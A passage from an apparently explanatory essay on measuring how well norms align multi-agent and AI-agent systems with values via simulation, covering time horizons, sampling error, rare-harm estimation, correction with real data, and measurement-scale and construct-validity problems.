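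The last row shows the trade-off. At two and five weeks, the simulator is reliable enough to establish that the rule has done harm so far. At ten weeks, the possible error exceeds the effect. At 20 weeks, the gain is slightly larger than the possible error, and at 40 weeks it is smaller. The possible error is largest at the horizons long enough to include the rule's benefits. A researcher who stops at five weeks gets a precise answer that would lead the owners to reject a good rule.

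The best way to report such a result is to plot the end-state score, with and without the norm, against the horizon. This requires no extra simulation, because a 40-week path already contains the shorter ones, but it does require more judging. With 500 paths for each arrangement and five horizons, the judge scores 5,000 states instead of 1,000.

The curve should mark the last week for which anyone has compared the simulator with real data. It also helps to choose one horizon in advance for the main result, such as the date when the owners plan to review the rule. Otherwise, a supporter of the rule could report week 40 and an opponent week 5, both quoting the same simulation correctly.

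The score may still change after the curve flattens. Lefebvre and Durand cite a theorem that, in a world with finitely many states and actions, the best strategy stays the same for all discount factors above some threshold. But a forum's owners can't tell from the theorem how many weeks that threshold corresponds to, or whether they have reached it.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

Any cut-off leaves out later consequences, and some philosophers think this undermines every attempt to judge actions by their results. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (James Lenman, 2000) argues that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Trivial acts can also have effects on this scale, because they change who meets whom and therefore who is born.

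The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Sparing the woman could equally have led to the birth of someone who prevented a war. The expected difference between a norm and its baseline is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{difference up to }l]+\mathbb{E}[\text{difference after }l]$$

If every possible later gain is matched by an equally likely loss of the same size, the second term is 0, so stopping early doesn't bias the estimate even if the later effects are enormous.

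Lenman rejects this reply. He doubts that ignorance entitles anyone to assign equal probabilities, and he argues that even if it did, the foreseeable effects would be a very weak reason to choose one act over another. He compares them to a single dog's broken leg in a decision about the D-Day landings. Tyler Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, answers that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when the long run is highly uncertain.

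In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts the cancelling argument only for cases of "simple cluelessness". For example, helping someone across a road delays a few cars, which may change which children are conceived, but there is no more reason to expect a bad result from helping than from not helping. In cases of "complex cluelessness", there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad later effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. Saving lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

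A forum's score avoids the largest of these problems because its states describe only the forum, so the score doesn't depend on whether a rule changes who is born. But a rule can still affect the forum years later. A post that appears a minute later because of the rule might start or prevent a quarrel next year. This is simple cluelessness, which the owners can ignore. A disclosure rule might also drive paid reviewers to a rival forum over several years, or persuade manufacturers to stop paying for praise. Those effects have identifiable causes, so the owners have no basis for assuming that they cancel.

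On Lenman's view, simulating 100 weeks instead of 10 hardly helps anyone learn a rule's total effect. A short-horizon score can still matter, but only if there is another reason to care about visible consequences, such as responsibility for foreseeable harm. If the cancelling argument is right, it is safe to stop simulating once only unpredictable effects remain. On Greaves's view, the owners have to list the later effects whose causes they can name, and estimate a range for each, before they stop.

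Suppose the end-state score is +0.10 at 40 weeks. If the owners think that later departures and changes in the industry could shift it by up to 0.05 in either direction, the rule still looks beneficial. If they think the shift could be anywhere from −0.30 to +0.20, the sign of the eventual score is unknown. A longer simulation would help only if the simulator used some evidence about why reviewers leave forums or why manufacturers stop paying them.

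## How many paths to sample and how to report the error

An average over simulated paths can differ from the true degree of alignment because the sample happens to contain unusual paths. Quadrupling the number of paths halves this sampling error. Adding paths doesn't reduce errors from the simulator or the judge, because the new paths contain them too.

In an example from *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026), a shopping agent recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The agent in the training data recommended both equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A common way to build simulated customers is to label each recorded conversation with its outcome and train a model to act out a given label. If the labels keep their old frequencies, half of the simulated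 customers will buy, even from a new agent that always recommends the first item and would sell to 80% of real customers. A million simulated conversations would put the success rate at 0.500, give or take 0.001, which is still 0.3 below the true rate.

### Sampling error in the prisoner's dilemma

When alpha always cooperates and beta plays at random, the incremental tax beats no tax by 0.0026. The score of a single ten-round path has a standard deviation of about 0.0155 under either norm, six times the difference. With n independent paths per norm, the standard error of the difference is

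$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0155^2+0.0155^2}{n}}\approx\frac{0.022}{\sqrt n}$$

It takes about 290 paths for the true difference to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With that many paths, an estimate would clear the threshold only half the time, since it is as likely to fall below the true difference as above it. Clearing it 80% of the time takes about 570 paths. Sierra and colleagues used 20,000, which makes the difference about 17 standard errors.

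The number of paths needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. In the invented figures for the booking agent, putting the rule in the instructions raises honesty by 0.24, and about 15 conversations per arrangement are enough for that difference to reach two standard errors. Adding detection and penalties raises honesty by a further 0.02, which takes about 1,600 conversations per arrangement to reach the same threshold.

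Most of the 290 paths in the prisoner's dilemma are also unnecessary. Much of the variation comes from how often beta happens to defect, which has nothing to do with the tax. If we score both norms on the same sequence of moves, an unlucky sequence lowers both scores by nearly the same amount. The standard deviation of the difference then falls from 0.022 to about 0.0004, so with five pairs of paths the difference is 13 standard errors from zero.

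### How much luck two conversations can share

Language models also use random numbers. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler picks one at random. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave pairs of models the same random numbers by running them with the same seed. They prove that

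$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}+2\,\mathrm{Cov}$$

where the variances are those of the difference in scores and Cov is the covariance of the two scores under shared randomness. Sharing therefore helps only if the scores tend to rise and fall together.

On multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter, sharing cut the number of samples needed by 40% for two Llama models of different sizes, and by up to 75% for very similar models. On mathematics and programming problems, it helped only when the models were nearly identical, such as a model and its compressed copy.

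A norm in the agent's instructions leaves the model unchanged, which is promising, but a conversation is much longer than one letter. Once the two agents write a different word, their later words have different contexts, so the 57th random number may choose a price in one conversation and a greeting in the other. A shared seed takes no extra effort where the designer controls the sampler, but it will probably help little after the first few messages.

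Other parts of the two conversations stay the same for longer. The customer's request and budget and the fare table are fixed before the conversations start. The designer can also draw outside events in advance, such as a fare selling out after the fourth message or an airline's website failing, and impose them on both conversations. Each kind of event needs its own list of random numbers, because with a single list, one extra search in one conversation would change the random numbers used for every later event in it.

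Suppose these shared conditions account for 60% of the variation in honesty scores and affect both arrangements equally. The paired scores then have a correlation of 0.6, and the number of pairs needed is 40% of the number of independent paths. For a margin of 0.05 on the booking agent's relative alignment, that means about 125 pairs instead of 313 independent paths. The standard error has to be calculated from the differences within pairs, because the formula for independent samples leaves out the correlation.

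When software blocks payment, the runs with and without the norm can share more of each simulated conversation than when the norm is a written instruction, because the agent behaves as it would without the block until its first blocked attempt. The designer can simulate each conversation once up to that point, then continue it both with and without the block. If the agent mentions the cheaper fare unprompted, nothing is blocked, and the difference for that pair is exactly 0.

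Sharing randomness changes how often one norm beats the other, but not the average difference between them. Suppose the agent mentions the fare 60% of the time with a rule and 50% without it. The rule wins 30% of independent pairs and loses 20%. With perfectly shared randomness, it wins 10% and never loses. The average difference is 10 percentage points in both cases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that win rates like these can rank three models differently depending on whether the models share randomness, so the average difference is safer to report.

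### A sample size that assumes nothing about the scores

Before the first run, nobody knows the standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size without it, using only the range of the scores. For n independent paths with end-state scores between −1 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|\text{sample mean}-\text{true mean}|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-nt^2/2}$$

Setting both the right-hand side and t to 0.05 gives n = 2 ln(40)/0.05², or about 2,950 paths to score one norm. Montes and Sierra ask only for a "sufficiently large" sample, and their 500 paths give a margin of 0.12 at the same confidence level. Estimating the difference between two norms' scores to within 0.05 takes about 5,900 paths per norm if the samples are independent. If scores range from 0 to 1, the required numbers of paths fall to a quarter.

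The bound is cautious because it allows for the case where half the scores are −1 and half are 1. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the usual normal approximation gives only about 140 paths for the same margin. It is sensible to estimate the standard deviation from 50 to 100 pilot paths and use it to set the number of paths. If scores are usually moderate but occasionally extreme, it is better to keep Hoeffding's figure, since a small pilot may miss the extremes.

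Both calculations require independent paths. Ten conversations from each of 50 starting situations make 500 paths, but if the starting situation accounts for 60% of the variance, they estimate a norm's score only as precisely as 78 conversations with 78 different starts. Using a new start for every pair is better. On a forum where threads influence one another, each simulated forum is one independent unit, however many threads it contains.

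The table gives the number of model calls the end-state version needs for a ten-message conversation, with one call per message and one for the judge. Scoring every step would raise the number from 11 calls per path to 20.

| Purpose | Paths per arrangement | Calls, with and without the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.24 at two standard errors | 15 | 330 |
| Effect of 0.02 at two standard errors | 1,600 | 35,200 |
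| Hoeffding margin of 0.05 on each score | 2,950 | 64,900 |
| 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs in 1 path of 1,000 | 3,000 | 66,000 |
| Sample size of Sierra and colleagues | 20,000 | 440,000 |
| Estimating a harm that occurs in 1 path of 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 22,000,000 |

The number of calls understates the computation, because the models process the whole conversation so far on each call. If messages average 100 words, the models process about 5,500 words per path, or 32 million words for all the paths in the Hoeffding row.

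### Rare harms

If a harm occurs in 1 path of 1,000, a sample of 200 paths has an 82% chance of containing no case of it, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. If n sampled paths contain no case of a harm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. For 200 paths, that bound is 1.5%, which is 15 times the true rate in this example.

A rare harm barely changes the mean, even when the sample contains it. If one path in 1,000 scores −1 instead of 0.6, the mean falls by 0.0016. Suppose every path scores 0.60 under norm A, while under norm B 99% of paths score 0.62 and 1% score −0.80. B has the higher mean, 0.606 against 0.600, but the mean of its worst 1% of paths is −0.80, against 0.60 for A. A report should therefore give the lower tail as well as the overall mean.

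Estimating the rate of a rare harm also requires a very accurate judge. If 1 path in 1,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 harmless paths, about two thirds of its flags will be false alarms. People should read every flagged path, plus a sample of the others to look for missed harms.

#### Making the harm happen more often

Importance sampling deliberately produces more of the dangerous paths and then gives each a smaller weight. If p is the normal probability of a path and q its probability in the altered simulation, then

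$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\mathbf 1\{\text{harm}\}\,\frac{p(\text{path})}{q(\text{path})}\right]$$

where **1**{harm} is 1 for a harmful path and 0 otherwise. Suppose an airline's website fails in 1% of bookings, and in a tenth of those the agent reveals another customer's details while improvising. The overall rate is 1 in 1,000. The designer simulates a failure in half of the paths and gives those paths a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Among 200 paths, about 10 will be harmful, and the estimate is 10 × 0.02/200 = 0.001. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,500 paths for the same precision.

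The risk is that harm can also arise without a website failure. Paths without one have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one leak among them would add about 0.01 to the estimate, ten times the original figure.

When nobody knows which conditions lead to the harm, the designer can alter the language model itself. The weight of a path is then a product of one ratio per token, which quickly becomes extreme. If the altered model makes each token of a 1,000-token conversation just 1% more likely, the weight is about 1/21,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered model to produce the event often while limiting how far it departs from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as particular tokens appearing in the output, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling,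 even counting the training. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, they were typically off by no more than a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method that steers a model's internal activations towards unsafe replies. Yang and colleagues put that method's efficiency gain at 10 to 20 times, for harms with a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

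Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead leave the model unaltered, pause generation at intervals and group the partial texts by how likely each seems to end in the harm. They copy those that seem more likely to, drop some of the others, and keep each group's total weight the same. For example, if 5 of 100 equally weighted conversations look dangerous, the designer could replace those 5 with 50 copies that share a total weight of 0.05. If three of the copies end in harm, they add 0.003 to the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the texts are grouped, although poor grouping makes it noisy. They tested the method on single replies, but a simulated conversation can also be paused and copied.

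These methods estimate how often the harm occurs in the simulation. If simulated customers never send the confused messages that cause a real agent to leak data, the estimate will be too low at any sample size.

### Correcting a simulation with real conversations

A control variate is a quantity that varies with the score and whose true average we know. In the prisoner's dilemma, a coin-tossing beta defects five times in ten rounds on average. If a small sample averages 5.2 defections, its equality scores will be slightly too low. Without tax, the error is about 0.0097 for each extra defection. Adjusting for this removes over 99% of the variance.

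Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions as the control variate. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the estimator for an average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat f(X_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat f(\tilde X_j)\right)$$

Here Y is a real score, f̂ is a simulated one, the X's are the n starting situations with real outcomes, and the X̃'s are N further starting situations with only simulated outcomes. The constant λ sets the weight given to the simulated scores.

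Suppose the travel company tries its rule on 100 real customers, and honesty averages 0.60. Simulated conversations starting from the same 100 requests average 0.70, and those starting from 5,000 other requests average 0.66. The simulator therefore overestimates honesty by 0.10, and the 100 requests were 0.04 easier than usual. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 0.60 − (0.70 − 0.66) = 0.56. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.58. The data determine the best λ, which is close to 0 when simulated honesty doesn't predict real honesty in individual conversations.

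The correction removes the simulator's average error in large samples if the real and simulated requests come from the same population and the company didn't train the simulator on the conversations it uses for the correction. With many simulated paths, the correction also reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 real conversations as informative as 133, and a correlation of about 0.7 makes them as informative as 200.

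In published studies, adding simulated responses to human ones has brought modest gains. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones in a study of moral dilemmas helped at most as much as adding 1,275 human decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found gains of up to 14% with 100 human responses. For a simple average, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of only about 0.35 between simulated and human responses. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the bias still needs the simulation.

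Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*. They had three Mistral models predict people's ratings of films, jokes, music and books from those people's earlier choices. With the correction, comparing two items required up to 30% fewer real people. But for some books and songs with a few extreme values, the 95% intervals contained the true average less than 95% of the time.

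They also propose a test that uses only the direction of the simulated effect. An ordinary test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction. If the simulation predicts that a rule helps, the researcher could allow 3.75% for "helps" and 1.25% for "harms". The total false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and the test keeps at least half of its usual power if the prediction is wrong. This suits forum owners who trust a simulation to predict the direction of an effect but not its size.

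For relative alignment, the real conversations must include some with the rule and some without it. If a simulator puts honesty 0.20 too low in both cases, as in an earlier example, the errors cancel when the two estimates are subtracted. Correcting only the baseline, because old conversations are plentiful, would lower the estimate from the correct +0.24 to +0.04.

#### Reweighting old conversations

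Off-policy evaluation estimates the effect of a new rule from conversations recorded without it. Each conversation gets a weight equal to its probability under the new behaviour divided by its probability under the old. In the invented figures, the agent mentions the cheaper fare plainly in 30% of old conversations and would do so in 60% under the rule, so those conversations get a weight of 2. Conversations with no mention fall from 70% to 30% and get a weight of 0.43. The average of the weighted honesty scores is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.60.

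The true figure is 0.65. The missing 0.05 comes from the 10% of conversations in which the agent would mention the fare in a slanted way, something it never did before. Reweighting the records can't recover behaviour they don't contain, which is a problem because norms are often meant to bring about new behaviour. The method also assumes that customers react to a given message the same way with and without the rule.

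Long conversations make the weights unstable. If each of ten messages is twice as likely under the rule, the conversation's weight is 1,024, and a few such conversations dominate the average. Similarly, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that for simulators trained on outcome labels, the variance of the ratio between real and simulated probabilities can grow geometrically with the number of turns when the new agent differs from the old one.

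Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, avoided this by evaluating single turns. Using 280 rated turns from seven users of a health coach, they compared ways of deciding when the coach should use tools such as web search. Always using a tool scored 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524, and never using one scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198. But users with low health literacy and high confidence did worse on both task results and satisfaction when the coach always used a tool, which the average hid. With seven users in four groups, that finding is based on very few people, but it is a good reason to report results by group.

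### A reporting template

Sampling error is usually the smallest source of uncertainty, and it is the only one for which standard software prints an interval. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), on moral decisions in healthcare, notes that minor changes to a prompt can substantially alter what simulated people say. According to *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents score lower when the simulated users are more realistic. A report should therefore include repeats of the whole estimate with different simulators, prompts, judges and starting sets. The table shows an invented report on two comparisons for the booking agent, each with 2,500 pairs of paths.

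| Relative alignment with honesty | Rule in the instructions, against no rule | Penalties added, against instructions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (95% sampling interval) | +0.24 (+0.23 to +0.25) | +0.02 (+0.01 to +0.03) |
| Three models as the customer | +0.24, +0.17, +0.09 | +0.02, −0.05, +0.04 |
| Five wordings of the prompts | +0.19 to +0.26 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Two model judges and a human panel | +0.24, +0.20, +0.18 | +0.02, +0.03, +0.01 |
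| Requests from three different months | +0.20 to +0.25 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| Corrected with 100 real conversations per arrangement | +0.19 (+0.11 to +0.27) | not done |
| Paths that leaked personal data | 2 without the rule, 3 with it | 3 without penalties, 2 with them |

The rule improves honesty in every version of the first comparison, but the size of the improvement ranges from 0.09 to 0.26, a much wider range than the sampling interval. The second comparison gives the company no finding about penalties, because one of the three customer models reverses the result, even though the sampling interval is positive and the result would pass a significance test. No ranking of norms counts as a finding if it flips between reasonable simulators. The leak counts are too small to rank anything, since distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 12,000 independent paths per arrangement.

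The spread across simulators is better reported as a range than as a confidence interval. The three models are not a random sample of possible simulators and may share the same mistake, so dividing their spread by the square root of three would be meaningless. The range also shows that a limited budget is better spent on more simulators than on more pairs. Cutting the sample from 2,500 pairs to 500 for each simulator would widen the interval in the first comparison only from ±0.014 to ±0.03, and the savings would pay for four more simulators.

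The company should decide which simulators count as reasonable before it sees the results, for example by requiring each one to pass the branching test against the company's booking system. Otherwise the company could drop any simulator that gave an inconvenient answer, and a critic could keep adding poor ones until one disagreed. If the company picks the best of many rules, it should also rerun the winner on new paths, because the luckiest of twenty equally good rules will score nearly two standard errors above their average.

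A ranking counts as flipped only if the reversal is larger than sampling error. If a simulator gives an estimate of −0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.02, the norm could still have a small benefit, and more paths are needed. An estimate of −0.05, with an interval from −0.06 to −0.04, contradicts the positive estimates from the other simulators, and sampling more paths would only confirm the disagreement.

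## What the resulting numbers can and cannot mean

Suppose the travel company's estimate has passed every check on sampling, simulators and judges, and its rule about cheaper fares raises honesty by 0.24. The meaning of that figure still depends on what the judge's scores represent. In the running example, a plain mention of the cheaper fare scores 0.9, a slanted mention 0.5 and no mention 0.2. Most people would agree with that order. It is harder to say whether going from 0.5 to 0.9 is a larger improvement than going from 0.2 to 0.5, but the average depends on the relative sizes of those improvements.

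Psychologists had the same dispute about loudness. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) describes a British committee, appointed in 1932, whose 19 members debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and never agreed. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it means to add sensations. Stevens answered that there are several kinds of measurement, and that each permits different calculations.

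On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order of the numbers means anything. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity. Stevens's test is to change the numbers and check whether the scale is still as useful for its purpose. If it is just as useful after squaring all its values, it isn't even an interval scale.

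### When only the order means anything

Suppose every path under norm A ends in a state that scores 0.5 for honesty, while paths under norm B end at 0 or 0.9 with equal chance. A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.45, so A ranks higher. Squaring every score keeps the states in the same order, but A then averages 0.25 and B averages (0 + 0.81)/2 = 0.405, so B ranks higher. If the judge's scores show only which state is more honest, the squared scores are equally valid, and neither ranking is the correct one. Fixing the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 doesn't help, because squaring leaves both unchanged.

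*Basic Measurement Theory* proves in general that an ordering fixes the numbers only up to a transformation that preserves the order. Luce and Narens (1981) call ordinal scales "far too weak to be useful for measurement".

Some claims depend only on the order of the states. The median state stays the same under any renumbering that keeps the order, and so does the share of paths that end in a chosen state or a better one. If that share is at least as high under one norm as under another, whichever state is chosen, then the ranking of the two norms also stays the same. For example, putting the booking rule in the agent's instructions raises the share of conversations with a plain mention from 30% to 60%, and the share with any mention from 30% to 70%. The rule therefore ranks above having no rule under any numbers that respect the order.

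Adding penalties doesn't pass. It raises the share of conversations with any mention from 70% to 90% but lowers the share with a plain mention from 60% to 50%. Adding penalties raises the score by 0.02 if a slanted mention counts as 0.5, but lowers it by 0.01 if a slanted mention counts as 0.4.

Researchers routinely average ordinal scores, and Stevens conceded that this often leads to useful results, though he thought the averages were wrong to the extent that the intervals were unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his classification as a guide to data analysis, especially in the design of statistical software. A ranking that reverses when 0.5 becomes 0.4 is fragile whether or not one accepts the classification. An easy precaution is to recompute the result with the squares and square roots of the scores, and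 to treat any ranking that changes as undecided.

### Comparing improvements

Getting from an ordinal scale to an interval scale takes a different kind of question. Instead of asking which of two states is better, the researcher asks which of two changes is larger. *Basic Measurement Theory* gives seven conditions that such comparisons must meet to yield an interval scale. One of them, for any four states a, b, c and d, is

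$$b-a\le d-c\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;c-a\le d-b$$

where b − a stands for the improvement from a to b. With numbers, this is simple algebra. With judgements, it is a real test, because a person or a model can easily say yes to the left side and no to the right. Another condition is that between any two states there is one exactly halfway. Text offers an enormous supply of intermediate states, but somebody has to write them and check that people agree on where they fall.

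The booking company can decide whether penalties do good overall without trusting the number 0.5. Penalties move 20% of conversations from no mention to a slanted mention, and another 10% from a plain mention to a slanted one. They therefore do good overall only if the improvement from no mention to slanted is more than half as large as the one from slanted to plain. To test this, the company could write a message that people place halfway between slanted and plain, then ask which improvement is larger, from no mention to slanted or from slanted to the halfway message.

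A judge that compares only neighbouring states can miss a gradual change. If a conversation becomes less honest in steps too small to notice, the judge scores every step 0, although the last state is plainly less honest than the first. Comparing a few states that lie far apart on each path would reveal the decline.

### Why "no change" is a better zero than "neutral"

Stevens points out that calendar dates form an interval scale, since every calendar chooses its own starting point, while periods of time form a ratio scale. Nobody would say that the year 2000 is twice the year 1000, but ten years are twice five years. State scores are like dates, and step scores are like periods. If someone replaces the state score f with af + b, where a is positive, the step score becomes

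$$\big(a f(s')+b\big)-\big(a f(s)+b\big)=a\big(f(s')-f(s)\big)$$

The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so a step that changes nothing scores 0 on every version of the scale. The same is true of relative alignment, which is also a difference. We can therefore say that one rule raises honesty twice as much as another, but not that a forum scoring 0.6 is twice as honest as one scoring 0.3.

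The end-state version has no natural zero. In the tax society of Montes and Sierra, an equality score of 0 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.5, but nothing about equality makes 0.5 neutral. If another designer put the zero at 0.4, some norms "aligned" with equality would become "misaligned" even though no agent's wealth had changed.

Even when ratings have a natural zero, the claim that a norm does more good than harm can depend on the rating scale having equal intervals, unless all the steps have ratings of the same sign. Suppose a judge rates changes directly, and only the order and sign of its ratings are meaningful. Three steps rated +0.2, +0.2 and −0.3 total +0.1. Cubing the ratings keeps their order and signs, but the total becomes 0.008 + 0.008 − 0.027 = −0.011.

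### Adding honesty to equality

Sierra and colleagues allow step scores to be averaged over several values, and acknowledge in a footnote that consequentialism eventually commits one to commensurable values, which share a common measure. Montes and Sierra keep every value's score between −1 and 1, partly to make values easier to compare, but scores with the same range can still be in different units. In their tax society, a gain of 0.1 in equality means that the Gini index for 200 people falls by 0.05. A gain of 0.1 in what they call fairness means that the average number of tax evaders in the poorest fifth rises by 0.5. The formulas don't establish that these gains are equally good.

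Suppose a forum rule changes honesty by +0.2 and equality by −0.1. The rule is beneficial if the two values count equally, since the average change is +0.05, but harmful if a point of equality is worth three points of honesty. It is safest to say that the rule does good overall if a point of equality is worth less than two points of honesty. If a rule improves both values, no such condition is needed.

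Some philosophers doubt that a correct exchange rate always exists. Ruth Chang distinguishes values that lack a common unit from values that can't be compared, and argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. A standard argument for this considers what happens when one option improves slightly. Suppose the forum's members find a disclosure rule, which favours honesty, neither better nor worse than an anonymity rule, which favours equality. If the two were equal, any small improvement to the disclosure rule would make it the better one, but often it wouldn't. An average can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

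The program in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) lets a policy-maker leave two values unranked, but it still has to produce a number, so it gives each value a weight with a random component. Chance then decides which of the unranked values counts for more, and possibly which norms the program selects, so an honest report would list the values separately.

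### Adding one person's scores to another's

Averaging over people raises the same question about units. Suppose one reader of a forum scores a rule +0.1 and another scores it −0.3, for a mean of −0.1. If the first reader rarely uses the ends of the scale, their +0.1 might express as much approval as someone else's +0.4. Counting it as +0.4 would change the mean to +0.05.

In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen worked out which comparisons between people each method of collective choice requires. Adding up gains requires a unit that means the same for everyone, but not a comparison of how well off people are to begin with. Choosing the arrangement that is best for the worst-off person requires comparing how well off people are. So for forum owners, a constant difference between a strict reader's scores and a lenient reader's cancels in a relative alignment, but a difference in how widely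 they spread their scores does not.

Using one language model as the judge hides disagreement among readers. The model puts every case on the same scale, but that scale is its own, and it may least represent the readers who care most about honesty. Asking readers to score the same ten example threads would show how differently they use the scale. It wouldn't prove that their units are equal, since a reader who gives more extreme scores may actually care more.

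### Whether the score tracks the value

All of this assumes that the score actually measures honesty or equality, a property social scientists call construct validity. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argue that many disputes about harmful software come from a mismatch between something unobservable, such as a person's creditworthiness, and the observable quantities used to measure it. Wallach and other researchers have since extended the argument to the evaluation of generative AI. They distinguish the broad concept, the precise definition an evaluator adopts, and the instrument that produces the scores. Errors can enter when evaluators define the concept or when they build an instrument to measure it.

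The prisoner's dilemma in Sierra and colleagues' paper contains both kinds of error. The paper offers four readings of "equality" from the point of view of the player alpha:

- *Equal totals* prefers states in which the two players' winnings are closer.
- *Equality without loss* prefers more equality, provided alpha's own gain isn't lower.
- *Gain without inequality* prefers a higher gain for alpha, provided equality isn't lower.
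- *Own gain* prefers a higher gain for alpha, regardless of equality.

Suppose both players have 10 and there is no tax. The table applies the paper's formulas to three possible next rounds. The last column gives Sierra and colleagues' ranking of the taxes when alpha always cooperates and beta plays at random.

| Reading | Both cooperate (16, 16) | Alpha alone defects (19, 10) | Beta alone defects (10, 19) | Reported ranking |
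|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 0 | −0.47 | −0.47 | Incremental tax first, the others tied |
| Equality without loss | +0.38 | +0.25 | 0 | All tied |
| Gain without inequality | 0 | +0.24 | −0.24 | All tied |
| Own gain | +0.38 | +0.47 | 0 | No tax, then fixed tax, then incremental tax |

The incremental tax ranks first under *equal totals* and last under *own gain*. This is partly a disagreement about definitions, which a simulation can't resolve. Most people would say that *own gain* is not a reading of equality, a point also made in its description.

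*Gain without inequality* has a different problem, in that its formula doesn't match its description. When alpha alone defects, it goes from perfect equality with beta to a lead of almost two to one. The description rules out a preference for that state, but the formula gives the step +0.24 because it rewards alpha for growing faster than beta. The formula for *equality without loss* also gives this step a positive score, although equality has fallen. Three hand-picked rounds are enough to find these errors, which averaging over 20,000 sampled paths would have hidden.

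The way a language model scores honesty is harder to inspect than a formula, but the same approach works. The travel company can write pairs of messages that differ only in tone, such as a warm and a curt mention of the €180 fare. If their honesty scores differ, the judge is partly measuring politeness. The company can also keep the tone and change a fact to make the message false. The judge is failing to measure honesty if the score stays the same.

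A norm can also make a proxy a worse measure of the value it stands for. A forum might measure honesty by the share of paid reviewers who disclose a payment. If a rule leads every reviewer, paid or not, to add the line "I may have received compensation", the share rises to 100%, but the line no longer helps readers tell who was paid. The proxy may have tracked honesty well before the rule existed, so anyone using it should test it on texts written under the rule.

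### A tax policy that makes evaders rich

Montes and Sierra's tax study shows that a valid calculation can be far from what people mean by a value. At each step, each of the 200 agents owes a common fund a share of its wealth, at a rate that depends on which fifth of the wealth ranking it is in. The fund grows by 5%, and the program then pays it out in shares that also depend on those fifths. Ten of the agents evade the tax. They pay the tax plus a fine if the program catches them, and the chance of being caught is at most one half.

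A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searched for the tax rates, payouts, detection rate and fine that scored highest after ten steps. It ran separately for equality, for fairness (evaders ending up in the poorest fifth) and for the two combined. The combined score is the product of the two scores, corrected so that two negatives don't produce a positive. The table shows how each highest-scoring set of norms scored on both values, along with a compromise that maximises the lower of the two scores.

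| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combination | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Highest lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| No movement of money | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |

The equality norms produce the equality that the formula measures. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, everyone ends up with similar wealth, but most of the evaders become the richest people in the society. The Gini index depends only on how wealth is spread, not on who holds it, so ten slightly richer evaders hardly affect the score. The fairness norms score 0.60 for equality but push most law-abiding agents into the lower half of the wealth range. These norms mainly tax the upper groups, where uncaught evaders gather, and give the money to the middle. The fine is 56%, lower than the 61% under the equality norms.

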